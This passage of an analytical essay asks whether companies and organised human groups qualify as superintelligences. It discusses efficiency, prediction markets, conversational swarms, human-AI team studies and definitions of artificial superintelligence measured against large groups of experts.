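where $e_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For one person this is 100. It is about 131 for ten people, 150 for a hundred and 165 for a thousand, so each tenfold increase in the size of the group adds less than the one before. For seven billion people the figure is somewhere near 230. (Miles, who ran a simulation, gave lower figures, such as 135 for a thousand people. They do not fit the standard deviation he stated, but they show the same pattern of diminishing returns.)

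As Miles says, real companies would do worse than this, because people with similar training tend to have similar ideas. If half the variance in quality is common to everyone in the group, the gain is multiplied by $\sqrt{0.5}$, and the expected quality of the best idea from a thousand people is only about 146. Fewer than sixty people thinking independently would do as well.

A company also has to recognise its best idea. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a professional commentator took for a mistake, but the move more or less won the game. Miles argues that a company of Go players would never have made the move, even if somebody had suggested it, because the people in charge would have thought it was bad. This limit is real, but he may overstate it. A drug company can discover in a trial that a compound works when none of its chemists expected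 it to. So organisations can adopt ideas that nobody would have recognised as good if they can test them without too much expense or risk, which is rarely possible with a merger or a war.

### Epistemic efficiency

Yudkowsky's more demanding thresholds concern efficiency, in roughly the sense in which economists call markets efficient. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to an observer if the observer cannot predict the direction of its errors. Let $q$ be the agent's estimate of some quantity $X$, and $I$ everything the observer knows, including the estimate. Then the condition is

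$$\mathbb{E}[X - q \mid I] = 0$$

The errors can be large, as long as the observer has no reason to expect them in one direction rather than the other. Short-run share prices are the standard example. A commenter on the AI Impacts survey of group performance said that we dismiss out of hand anyone who claims to predict 10% changes in large companies' share prices from public information. Some share price may well be 10% too low today, but we do not know which one.

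Companies' own estimates are not usually this good. Suppose a software firm announces a product for March. Its engineers have seen the last six products arrive about four months late, so they expect this one in July. Because they can predict the direction of the firm's error, the firm is not epistemically efficient relative to its own staff.

The firm could do better with an internal prediction market. Employees would trade a contract that pays a dollar if the product is ready by March. A price of 20 cents would indicate a chance of about 20%, and anyone who thought the true chance was higher could expect to profit by buying. Arbital allows that a company with such a market might be efficient in a few limited domains, if enough people took part and the company subsidised the trading. But extremely few companies have one, perhaps because the forecasts often embarrass overconfident managers.

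Yudkowsky regards the share prices of large companies as efficient, but this does not mean the companies themselves are. Investors set these prices, and a share price often falls sharply just after the company does something stupid. In such cases investors assess the decision better than the managers who made it.

### Instrumental efficiency

Instrumental efficiency is the corresponding idea for choices. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to an observer if the observer cannot find a better strategy for the agent's goals than the one the agent chooses. The AI Impacts commenter gave the example of a modern chess program, which even a strong human player should treat as instrumentally efficient. If the program makes a move that looks pointless, the player should conclude that he has missed something.

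When a company does something that looks foolish, by contrast, we often suspect that it is foolish, and the commenter argued that we are often right. A company's share price commonly rises as soon as it fires its chief executive or abandons a policy that many investors had known for years was a mistake. The mistake persisted because the investors could not make money by correcting it. An investor can sometimes do so by buying enough shares to replace the management, but that is expensive, and many mistakes are not worth a takeover.

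The commenter also said that if companies were instrumentally efficient, we could get the best nuclear power station any human could imagine by paying a company for it under a well-designed contract. Nobody thinks contracts are that good. Markets would not help either, because a share market sets prices and does not choose between designs. Nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars on trading so that the traders produce a reactor blueprint. Arbital makes the same point about organisations in general: nobody knows how to combine people's strategic judgement the way prediction markets combine their forecasts.

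We can't say that a company has chosen badly unless we know what it was trying to achieve. Arbital calls the aims of companies "pseudo-goals", partly because their members want different things. An executive may turn down a profitable plan because she could be personally liable if it went wrong. That may be a sensible decision for her even though it is a mistake for the shareholders.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander gives an example that may not involve a mistake. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), he replies to an essay in which the science fiction writer Ted Chiang compared superintelligent AI with capitalism. Alexander writes that Facebook "knows" people enjoy meaningful relationships offline, because its employees know it, but has no incentive to use the knowledge. Someone who points out that Facebook could make its users happier has therefore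 found a goal that Facebook does not have, rather than a better strategy for the company. Alexander puts companies and future superintelligences in one category, non-human optimisers, but warns against taking the comparison too far. The category does not require any particular level of skill, since he also includes evolution, which optimises relentlessly for reproductive success but cannot plan.

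Even allowing for cases like Facebook's, companies still make many plain errors, so Yudkowsky seems right that they are not instrumentally efficient relative to people in general.

### Efficient relative to whom?

The AI Impacts commenter concluded that companies are not superintelligences because they are not efficient. Someone replying on the same page agreed that existing companies are inefficient compared with the best other human institutions, but noted that efficiency seems to be relative. They gave the example of the market, which combines the intelligence of many more people than a company does. A company might seem inefficient compared with the market but not compared with an individual.

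Markets show that epistemic efficiency depends on the comparison, though more clearly for estimates than for strategies. The market in a large company's shares is probably efficient relative to an ordinary person, who has no better estimate of what the shares will be worth next week, but not relative to someone with inside information. It would therefore be misleading to call the market efficient or inefficient without saying relative to whom.

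The number of observers also matters a lot. Suppose a company makes a decision so good that any given outsider has a one in 100,000 chance of thinking of a better one. If a million people follow the company, about ten of them will think of something better. Their letters and blog posts will later make the company look stupid, although each of them would probably have done worse running it. Yudkowsky's claim that a human can often see a better strategy could mean that at least one person can, or that a particular person we could have picked in advance can. Only the second would show that the company is no better at strategy than an individual.

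Superintelligence does not obviously require efficiency either. A system could meet Bostrom's 1998 definition and still make an occasional mistake that a human noticed, as a grandmaster sometimes makes a blunder that a club player can see. Efficiency relative to all of humanity is a stricter requirement, so a company's failure to meet it does not prove that the company fails the 1998 definition.

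### Unpredictability and speed

Another of Yudkowsky's thresholds is that humans should be unable to predict what the agent will do. If we could predict every move of a much better chess player, we could play as well as she does by making the moves we predicted, though we can still predict that she will win. Arbital calls this Vingean unpredictability, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, and says that companies generally lack it because they consist of humans. A rival's managers have the same kind of mind, so they can usually imagine the options a company is considering. The exception is a company whose researchers have discovered something nobody else knows, such as a new chemical reaction. Its competitors cannot guess that its next product will depend on that reaction.

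Understanding every member of a group does not always let us predict what the group will do. We can understand every buyer and seller in a market and still be unable to predict the price, mostly because there are so many of them. This does not mean that the market has a plan beyond our understanding. The exception for groups that know things outsiders do not is also broader than it first seems. A large research laboratory often has such knowledge, so within its own field it can surprise even very clever people.

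Companies have no basic speed advantage over their members, because speed does not parallelise. AISafety.info, a site that answers questions about AI risk, gives the example that no number of people working together could write an operating system in one minute. Miles explains this using throughput and latency, two quantities that engineers use to describe networks. Throughput is how much work gets through a system in a given time, and latency is how long a single item takes. A one-terabyte disk that takes two days to arrive by post has carried data about 800 times as fast as a 56-kilobit dial-up line, but the recipient has to wait two days for the first byte. Similarly, a company can process a million insurance claims in a year, but it may need months to decide on a change to the claim form.

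Having more people speeds up a parallel task, such as adding up a thousand numbers, but not a serial one, such as a simulation in which each second depends on the one before. A company cannot react faster than the people a decision has to pass through, and it is usually much slower.

Slowness alone does not disqualify a group, since speed is only one of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, but it makes breadth harder to achieve. Anyone who has to calm a frightened patient or negotiate face to face must respond within seconds, and only one or two members of the group can contribute in that time.

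### Ten thousand physicists

AISafety.info concludes that companies are superintelligent only in a limited sense. They come closest to collective superintelligence, but they lack both speed and quality. The site argues that ten thousand average physicists working together to invent general relativity would probably fail, and that Einstein succeeded because he was thinking on a qualitatively higher level.

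Nobody has run this experiment, and Einstein did not work entirely alone. He relied on his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, for much of the geometry. In November 1915 the mathematician David Hilbert was also working on the equations, after hearing Einstein lecture on the theory that summer. The example also concerns average physicists, whereas the real community included Einstein. It suggests that numbers are a poor substitute for ability, but not that a community with very able members must fall short.

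One reader of the article disagreed with it more deeply, arguing that organised minds differ from minds working separately. With clever enough organisation, the reader argued, ordinary minds might together imitate a greater one and achieve its depth or even its speed.

This seems wrong for speed. If each step takes a person one second, a chain of a thousand steps takes nearly seventeen minutes however the group is organised. A good organiser might find a shorter chain, but could not make the steps faster. The claim is harder to rule out for depth. To imitate Einstein, somebody would have to divide his thinking into pieces that an average physicist could manage, and get each piece to the right physicist at the right time. No existing organisation has a method for doing that.

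## The case that people and tools could be organised into a superintelligence

Perhaps present groups fall short of superintelligence only because their members are badly connected. The staff of a large company may together know how to fix most of its problems, but an employee who knows how to fix one often never meets the person who decides what to do about it. On this view, better ways of combining what people know could produce a superintelligence without making any individual cleverer.

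### Engelbart's programme and Bostrom's doubts

The American engineer Douglas Engelbart set out a programme of this kind in a 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*. He thought of a problem-solver as a person together with the language, tools and methods they have learned to use, so improving any of these makes the whole more capable. To show how much tools matter, he tied a pencil to a brick and timed how long it took to write with it. If pencils had always been that heavy, he argued, our records and perhaps our ways of thinking would have developed differently.

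In 1968 Douglas Engelbart's laboratory demonstrated the mouse, linked documents and a screen that two people miles apart could work on together. He later described his aim as raising "collective IQ". He expected progress to compound if groups that build tools for working together also used those tools themselves, because each improvement would make the next one easier.

Most of these inventions are now standard in offices, yet companies still make the obvious mistakes that Yudkowsky complains of. This shows that the tools alone are not enough, but it doesn't refute Engelbart, who thought people would have to change their methods as well.

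Bostrom's 2014 book treats better networks and organisations as one possible route to superintelligence. He thought three things limit a group: the ability of its members, the effort of communicating, and distortions such as status games and the hiding of bad news. Engelbart's tools make communication easier, and better rules might reduce the distortions. Bostrom expected these gains to arrive sooner than gains from biologically enhancing the brain. He thought they might produce a weak form of superintelligence in the long run, but were more likely to help people reach superintelligence by some other route.

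His doubt is reasonable because neither remedy makes the members more able. If a team spends half its working hours on meetings and office politics, abolishing both would only double the time it spends on its real work. A better method could help much more if it combined pieces of knowledge that are useless separately, as the methods below are meant to do.

### Prediction markets

A prediction market is meant to avoid office politics by paying people for being right, whatever their rank. In the earlier example, a company's staff trade a contract that pays a dollar if a product is ready by March. The trading could work as follows.

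1. A computer program quotes a price for the contract and agrees to trade with anyone at that price.
2. An engineer who thinks the contract is worth more than the price buys some. The program raises the price as she buys, and she stops when it matches her own estimate of the probability.
3. The next trader starts from the price she left, and moves it again if he knows something she did not.
4. In March the company pays whoever holds winning contracts.

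The economist Robin Hanson devised a well-known rule for setting the price. If traders hold $q_1$ contracts that pay if the product is ready and $q_2$ contracts that pay if it is not, the price of the first kind is

$$p = \frac{e^{q_1/b}}{e^{q_1/b} + e^{q_2/b}}$$

where $b$ is a number that the company chooses, and a larger $b$ means that it takes more money to move the price. Say that $b$ is 100 and the price is 50 cents, but the engineer thinks the chance is 80%. She buys about 139 contracts for $92. If the product is ready she makes $47, and if it is late she loses the $92. By her own estimate she can expect to gain about $19, and she would expect less if she pushed the price either higher or not as high. The company can lose at most $69, however many people trade, and this is what it pays for the forecast.

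Under this rule, a trader profits only by moving the forecast closer to the truth, so the market gives people a reason to look for information that others have missed.

Hanson also proposed using markets to make decisions. A board considering whether to dismiss its chief executive could open two markets in the company's future share price, one for if she stays and one for if she goes. Once the board decides, it cancels the trades in the market for the option it rejected and refunds the money. If traders expect the shares to be worth $50 with her and $54 without her, the board has a reason to dismiss her. Hanson suggested that governments could work similarly. Voters or their representatives would choose a measure of national welfare, and market prices would show which policies traders expected to raise it.

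This is the most direct answer to Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody knows how to combine people's judgement about strategy. But the traders estimate what will happen if the board dismisses her, which is not quite the same as the effect of dismissing her. Suppose everyone knows that the board would dismiss her only after discovering a fraud. Traders would then expect a low share price if she goes, even if keeping her would be worse. Somebody also has to think of the options, since the market only compares them.

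Louis Rosenberg, an American engineer who promotes a rival method, objects that early trades influence later ones and so produce bubbles. His main evidence in *Collective Superintelligence* (Rosenberg, 2025) is an experiment on online forums, where a random first upvote made further positive ratings 32% more likely. But forum voters lose nothing by following the crowd, whereas traders can make money by betting against a price that is too high. His other criticism, that a price does not come with reasons, is stronger. A board that learns there is a 20% chance of finishing by March, for example, still doesn't know what is causing the delay.

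Traders may even have a reason to withhold what they know until they have finished trading. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) suggests paying a chosen group of forecasters according to the accuracy of their joint predictions, which would give them a reason to share information. But in a large group, each member has little effect on the joint score and may leave the work to others.

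### Rewards for improving the group's forecast

Rewarding members for what they each contribute to the group's accuracy could in principle avoid both problems. Guocheng Wang, Qi Su, Long Wang and Joshua Plotkin studied this kind of reward in *Individual incentives that promote collective intelligence*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. In their mathematical model, individuals make predictions, the group averages those predictions, and they tend to copy whoever is earning more.

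Rewarding each person's accuracy works badly here. If floor area is the best single guide to the price of a house, the people who look at floor area earn the most and everyone else copies them. Soon nobody looks at the condition of the roof, and the group knows no more than one of its members.

The alternative reward for person $A$ is

$$\pi_A = Y_A (Y - \hat{Y})$$

where $Y_A$ is that person's prediction, $\hat{Y}$ is the group's and $Y$ is the true value. Suppose the group predicts that sales will rise by 4%, and they rise by 6%. The error is 2, so someone who predicted a rise of 5% earns 10 points, and someone who predicted a fall of 1% loses 2. Oddly, a person who predicted 20% earns 40 points, although he was much further out than the group. But the group's average was too low, and he was pulling it up. As people copy the high earners the average rises, and once the group stops making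 systematic errors nobody gains by pulling in either direction. The group ends up doing what statisticians call linear regression, with each piece of evidence given about the right weight, although no member knows the weights.

A single vote works only when the evidence adds up in a simple way. Wang, Su and Plotkin (2026) prove in *An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines* that it cannot solve harder problems, whatever the reward. Suppose a restaurant succeeds if its food and prices are both high-class or both basic, and fails if they do not match. Some voters know only about the food and others only about the prices. No one can predict whether the restaurant will succeed from either fact alone, so adding up the votes is no better than a coin toss.

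Their solution is to divide the voters into groups, let each group reach a verdict, and then take the majority verdict. They also reward people only when their opinion could have changed their own group's verdict. In simulations with about 10,000 individuals in 101 groups, the population got 92% to 97% of cases right on four problems with two factors each. More complicated problems needed more layers. On one with six factors, the best two-layer arrangement was right 57% of the time, compared with 87% for three layers and 90% for four.

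These results support the idea that organisation can give a group abilities that none of its members has. Each simulated individual sees only one factor and could never solve the problem alone. But the finished population amounts to a small neural network, as Wang and colleagues point out, and one person who could see all the factors could train such a network on a laptop. The population far outperforms its members mainly because the model makes them so limited.

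The rewards also require somebody to find out the right answer after each round, and the population needs many rounds to learn. This is possible with sales forecasts but not with a choice between two constitutions. Real people may also respond to rewards differently from people in the model. In an experiment by Bazazi (2019), participants estimated quantities and earned money for either their own performance or their group's. The crowd did worse when people could see one another's answers, and rewards for individual performance damaged its judgement by making people conform.

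### Conversational swarms

Rosenberg's method, which he calls conversational swarm intelligence, lets people give one another reasons. This is hard to do with everyone in one room, because conversation breaks down as a group grows. Rosenberg puts the ideal size for a conversation at four to seven people. With ten or twelve, people start taking turns giving speeches, and with more than about twenty, one person talks while the rest listen.

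His company's software, Thinkscape, divides a crowd into groups of about five who talk by text or voice. Each group also contains an AI agent based on a large language model. The agent follows the discussion, picks out the main points and sends them to agents in other groups, which present them as their own remarks. Suppose someone in one group notices that a bridge design ignores the wind. Her agent passes this on, and a minute later people in six other groups may be arguing about wind. If they find the point convincing, their agents pass it on again; otherwise it stops spreading. Meanwhile, the software estimates how strongly people support each option, and at the end it chooses the one with the most support.

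The agents add no information of their own. A loud or senior person can dominate only one small group, because the other groups hear the argument from an agent. A hundred people in fourteen groups also start with fourteen different ideas, whereas a single meeting tends to follow the first speaker's idea.

Rosenberg defines a collective superintelligence as a group that solves complex problems better than any of its members. This definition is close to the best-member standard and much easier to meet than either of Bostrom's, since even a good quiz team could qualify.

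Rosenberg heads Unanimous AI, which sells Thinkscape, and he and his colleagues ran the main tests of it. In *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a pilot study* (2023), Rosenberg and Willcox asked people to estimate the number of gumballs in a jar from a photograph. In *Towards Collective Superintelligence* (2024), Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues gave groups an IQ test. The same team had groups choose players for a fantasy football contest in *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations* (2024). Rosenberg also reports a similar test with baseball.

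| Task | People in the swarm | Result for the swarm | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumballs in one jar | 241 | 12% error | Average individual 55%; combined survey answers 25%; GPT-4 42% |
| Raven's IQ test | Groups of about 35 | 80.5% correct | Average of 35 people working separately 45.7%; simulated voting 64.1% |
| Fantasy football, 11 weeks | 25 to 30 | Better than 66% of individuals | Individual choices in a survey |
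| Fantasy baseball, 10 weeks | 25 | 73rd percentile | Members averaged the 50th percentile |

The gumball result is hard to interpret because there was only one jar, and the group may have been lucky. Some of the 241 people making estimates were probably closer than the swarm. The fantasy sports tests are more informative because they ran for weeks. In both, the swarm did clearly better than a typical individual and clearly worse than the best. In another test, groups of 75 people thought up new uses for everyday objects. Most participants said they preferred the swarm to an ordinary chat room and that it surfaced better solutions, but this was their judgement rather than a measurement of the ideas.

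### What the IQ result means

The IQ study has the most striking result. It used Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, in which each question shows a pattern of shapes with one missing, and the test-taker chooses the missing shape from eight options. The groups had four minutes for each question. Rosenberg and colleagues converted their average score into an IQ of 128 with the usual formula:

$$100 + 15 \times \frac{80.5 - 45.7}{18.6} \approx 128$$

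Here 45.7 is the average percentage score of the 35 paid volunteers who took the test separately, and 18.6 is the standard deviation of their scores. The formula sets their average at 100 by assumption. So 128 means that the groups did much better than that sample, but it is weak evidence of how the groups would rank in the general population.

It is also unclear whether the groups beat their own best members, because their members did not take the test alone. None of the 35 other people who did take it alone scored as high as the average group, which is encouraging. However, if scores follow a normal distribution with that average and spread, the best of 35 people will on average get about 85% right, slightly more than the swarm. A group could therefore have reached 80% largely by finding out which member had seen the pattern. That would still be useful, since companies often fail to do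 it, but it would not meet the best-member standard.

The comparison with voting has a similar gap. Rosenberg and colleagues simulated a vote by drawing answers at random from people who had worked alone, which gave 64.1%. In the swarm, people talked within small groups, and agents linked the groups together. Ordinary conversation among five people might explain much of the difference, so measuring the agents' contribution would require testing small groups that talk but have no links between them.

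Even a perfect score would not show that a swarm is generally intelligent. We take a person's score on Raven's test as a sign of general intelligence because people who do well on it also tend to do well on many other mental tasks. Psychologists established this by giving many tests to the same people, and a swarm might not follow the same pattern. The results in the table are mixed. The 73rd percentile in fantasy baseball corresponds to about 109 on the IQ scale, and beating 66% of individuals at football corresponds to about 106. (Luck plays a large part in fantasy sports, so even a very skilled group would rarely finish near the top every week.)

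A test with known answers can show that a group is better than most people, but it cannot show that the group can solve problems beyond every individual. Someone had to work out the answers in order to mark the test, and some individuals get almost every question right. A new proof or a working design would be better evidence, because a specialist can check it even if no specialist could have produced it.

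### Teams of people and AI systems

The agents in the IQ study only carried messages. In *Amplifying Human Creativity and Problem Solving with AI Through Generative Collective Intelligence*, Kehler, Page and colleagues (2025) go further and propose making AI systems members of the group that both take part in discussions and organise what the group learns. They think people are better at understanding causes and context, and AI is better at handling large amounts of information. Kehler is chief scientist of CrowdSmart.ai, a company that works on such systems.

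One of their methods turns people's preferences into scores. In one example, ten people compare three handles for a spatula, two at a time. Seven prefer A to B, six prefer A to C, and eight prefer B to C. The method looks for scores such that a handle's chance of being chosen over another equals its share of the two handles' combined score. The best fit is about 0.47 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.17 for C (Kehler and colleagues give rounder figures). The scores show the group that A came first and by how much, and the AI can update them as more people take part. But the scores measure what people prefer, so if all ten people are wrong about which handle will melt, the scores will reflect that mistake.

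In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, the Meta researchers Weston and Foerster (2025) apply a similar idea to AI research. They want to build AI that is good at doing research with people, from choosing a problem to analysing the results. Many AI laboratories hope instead to build systems that improve themselves without human help. Weston and Foerster argue that collaboration would be faster, because people and AI currently have different strengths, and safer, because people could steer the work at each stage. They use "co-superintelligence" to mean that AI would help people reach abilities beyond their present ones.

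Neither paper tests whether such a team does better than its best member, but many experiments have tested this on a small scale. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

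The average hides a large difference between two kinds of case. When the person was better than the AI, the team beat both of them, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same set of experiments:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
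| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In over 95% of the human-AI systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. They suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the advice is wrong, while people who can hardly distinguish a fake review from a real one, for example, overrule the AI at the wrong times. Giving each partner the parts of the task it does best might work better, but only three of the experiments did this, too few to show a reliable benefit.

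These experiments are now mainly of historical interest because most used AI systems that could do only one thing. Later work has partly weakened the result. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall loss or gain in the studies from 2022 and 2023. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the same 74 papers and reports that most gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Teams did somewhat better in studies that told people whether their answers had been right, although the evidence is tentative.

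The newest results are less encouraging. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, again finds that people do better with AI than without it, by 0.53 standard deviations across 1,955 results. Only 171 results also included the AI working alone, and in these the team did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations. The margins of error are too wide to say that teams have got worse since 2024, but there is no sign that more capable AI has solved the problem. The pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found suggests that the losses will grow as AI overtakes people at more tasks.

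These experiments do not rule out superintelligent mixed teams. Most are short and involve tasks that either partner can do alone, so they leave out anything like the work of a hospital. They do show that adding a second intelligent partner does not always improve performance, and that a team can easily outperform its human members without outperforming its AI.

### When the success belongs to the people

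If people and an AI together achieve something that looks like collective superintelligence, we can check whether both contributed by comparing the team's result with how well each would have done alone. The bird-watchers and their AI both contributed, because the team did better than either would have alone. In the hotel task, the team scored 69% but the AI would have scored 73% alone, so the people did not improve the result.

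Engelbart's pencil is a simpler case. A novelist would find it hard to finish a novel without something to write with, but nobody credits the pencil with the book, because it can't write anything by itself. AI differs from earlier tools because it can often do the whole task. The agents in the IQ test are fairly close to the pencil, since they only passed on what people had said. In the baseball test, another set of agents supplied statistics about the players, and 87% of participants agreed that this made their decisions stronger. We cannot tell how much of the result was due to these agents without comparing swarms with and without them.

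People might contribute something that a score doesn't measure, such as choosing the goal or rejecting a plan that would succeed but would be cruel. Rosenberg gives this as a main reason for including people in mixed groups, since he fears that managers will otherwise leave important decisions to AI. But the people in a mixed group may have little influence. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, a review of research on mixed groups, point out that a machine's output can gain authority simply because an organisation's rules delegate a decision to the machine. A manager who signs every recommendation without reading it is still responsible for the results but does not improve the decisions.

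Weston and Foerster want people to remain a necessary part of all decision-making. They also expect AI to far surpass people at every task in the long run. If that happens, good results will no longer depend on people, though the rules may still require their consent. There may be excellent reasons for such rules, but such a team would be an artificial superintelligence under human supervision, not a group of people who had become superintelligent by organising well.

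## Human organisations as the standard for artificial superintelligence

Organisations may be more useful as a standard for judging machines than as candidates for superintelligence themselves. No individual designs an airliner or takes a drug from the laboratory to the pharmacy alone, so a machine that outperformed every individual might still do these things worse than a company does.

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind define ASI roughly as a system that has superhuman abilities in virtually all areas of human activity and outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. This excludes AlphaFold, because it only predicts the shapes of proteins. It also excludes a machine that equals human experts in many fields but does not surpass them, though they grant that such a machine would arguably be a weaker form of superintelligence.

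They compare machines with groups because an ASI might consist of millions of copies of one program, and it is hard to say whether that would be one individual or many. If an ASI has to outperform groups in either case, that question doesn't need to be settled.

The "collective" standard is the best that a large, well-coordinated group, recruited from all of humanity, could hypothetically achieve. The group may leave a task to its best member, so the standard is never lower than that of the best individual. To pass at novel-writing, for example, a machine must outdo the best novelist. The standard is also higher than that of any real organisation, since real ones have internal rivalries and poor communication, so a machine could outperform every company and government and still fall short of it.

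### Two hundred thousand person-years

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the standard with tens of thousands of expert-level people who spend ten years on one problem, using the technology and textbooks of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better than such a group, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time or less. If there are 20,000 experts, their work amounts to

$$20{,}000 \times 10 = 200{,}000 \text{ person-years}$$

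or about 5,000 working lives of forty years each. The machine has to do better than this within a year. A machine that thought exactly as well as one expert, but ten times as fast, would do ten person-years of work in that time. It would take 20,000 of these machines, perfectly coordinated, just to equal the group.

These numbers are not a precise threshold. The same work's summary describes the standard only as thousands of experts working for years. Two thousand experts working for five years would fit that description, but their total of 10,000 person-years is a twentieth of the first figure.

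Person-years also don't measure how long things take. If 200,000 people work for one year, they put in as many person-years as the original group, but neither they nor a machine could find out within that year how patients are doing five years after an operation. Genewein and colleagues list this among the limits on any ASI, because nobody can speed up an experiment on a living body unless a computer can simulate it well enough. Applied strictly, the tenfold speed-up requirement would therefore stop any machine from qualifying at long clinical trials, so it makes more sense to apply it only to the thinking.

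### Why the technology dates from 2010

People become more capable as their tools and education improve, so a standard based on human performance keeps rising. In an extreme case described by Genewein and colleagues, people could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and giving it the task, so no machine could outperform people by that standard. Fixing the technology at 2010 prevents this, as long as the group could not build an ASI within its ten years. It also avoids Katja Grace's objection to Bostrom's definition, that the threshold for groups rises as groups improve.

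The assumption is that an ideally coordinated group could not build an ASI in ten years. The decade to 2020 gives this some support, since by its end researchers had built programs that wrote fluent paragraphs but nothing close to an ASI. An ideally coordinated group might have got further.

The group could still build lesser AI systems. In 2010 nobody could reliably work out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, and by the end of 2020 AlphaFold could do so for a great many proteins. Experts who had started on that problem in 2010 might have built something similar. So the machine has to compete with people using whatever AI they could invent in ten years.

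The fixed date also gives the machine an advantage. In 2012, biologists turned CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, into a tool for editing genes. A machine asked to cure an inherited disease today could use that tool from the start, whereas the group of 2010 would have to invent it, so part of the machine's lead would come from the biologists' work. This advantage grows with time, because a machine in 2060 could draw on fifty years of discoveries that the group lacked. A fairer test would give the machine only what people knew in 2010, but the definition does not require that.

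For practical decisions we usually want a more recent comparison. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper on how to grade progress towards AGI, leave open whether the people in such tests may use tools, including AI. They think it depends on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, they would prefer to compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative. Similarly, a government considering giving its vaccine research to a machine should compare the machine with today's researchers and their software, rather than with the experts of 2010.

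### When adding people no longer helps

Genewein and colleagues considered another definition, called "human obsolescence", which needs no date. Under this definition, a machine would be an ASI if it performed virtually as well alone as it did together with a large group of people.

They rejected this definition partly because it sets a higher standard, perhaps a much higher one. Suppose a machine designs a far better bridge than any team of engineers could design without it, but a thousand engineers working with the machine find a way to make the bridge 5% cheaper. The machine is not yet an ASI under this definition because the engineers can still improve its work. If people learn to use AI well, they might keep making such improvements long after machines outperform every group working without them.

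They also thought the name would mislead people. Even if nobody could add anything to the machine's thinking, people would still be needed to use it for something they found worthwhile. For example, engineers might have nothing to add to the design of a bridge, but the town would still have to decide whether it wanted a bridge or a ferry.

People may also fail to improve an AI's results because they use it badly. In Vaccaro and colleagues' example of fake hotel reviews, people made the AI's results worse, even though the AI was wrong about more than a quarter of reviews and so was not superintelligent at spotting fakes. The definition works only if people make the best possible use of the AI, which includes leaving it alone when they cannot help.

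### Definitions that use individuals

Many other definitions compare the machine with individuals. Morris and colleagues grade a system against adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing compares it only with people who are literate and fluent in English. An "Expert" system reaches at least the 90th percentile and an "Exceptional" one at least the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms 100% of humans, and it is an ASI if it does so at a wide range of tasks. Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg, who co-wrote the paper with Morris, also worked on the DeepMind definition, which keeps roughly this top level but replaces the individual experts with large groups.

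In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes a system that is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields". In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) says that AGI is often seen as matching human performance at all tasks, and that superintelligence goes far beyond that level. Neither description depends on what groups of people can do.

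The choice of standard could have legal consequences. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, released by the Future of Life Institute on 22 October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely. The accompanying text describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

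"All humans" could mean each human separately or everyone working together. The first reading is more natural, and it makes the ban stricter. A law that used the DeepMind standard would let a company build a machine better than any living person at everything, as long as large groups of experts could still outperform it.

### A machine that passes one standard and fails the other

A machine could be slightly better than the best living person at every intellectual task, from proving theorems to consoling a friend, but work at human speed and need so much computing power that its owner could run only one copy. It would outperform 100% of humans, so it would be an ASI by the standard of Morris and colleagues.

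Now the owner asks the machine to design an airliner. Suppose a company would need 5,000 engineers for six years, or 30,000 person-years. Even if the machine does the work of ten engineers, it will take 3,000 years. It fails the DeepMind standard on this project and would fail it on most other large projects.

If computers then become cheap enough to run 100,000 copies, the machines together can do a million person-years of work in a year. The airliner would take them far longer than the eleven days this rate implies, because much of the work has to wait for earlier steps, but they might well finish before the company did. Since no copy is cleverer than the original, the gap between the two standards may depend largely on how many copies the owner can afford and how well they work together. For this reason, Genewein and colleagues treat running more copies of an AGI as a possible route to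 ASI, though they say nobody yet knows for which tasks it would work.

*Keep the Future Human* would count a machine that could replace a hospital's specialists as full AGI, but not as superintelligence. Its example is a system that could analyse all of a research hospital's patient data, read every new medical paper, run the clinical trials and organise the staff rota, at least as well as the hospital's top specialists in each area.

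### Does the definition allow superintelligent organisations?

Genewein and colleagues compare the way AGIs might combine into an ASI with the way human intelligence combines into "superintelligent social and organizational entities". Calling organisations superintelligent does not fit their own definition, even ignoring the requirement that an ASI be artificial. An organisation cannot exceed the best that a large, well-coordinated group could do, because it is itself a group, and usually not a very well-coordinated one.

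It could do so only with newer technology. A research institute today can predict protein shapes better than people could with the tools of 2010, but no institute has that sort of lead on virtually every task. They probably meant "superintelligent" more loosely, since they go on to say that a research institution can solve problems too broad for any one polymath.

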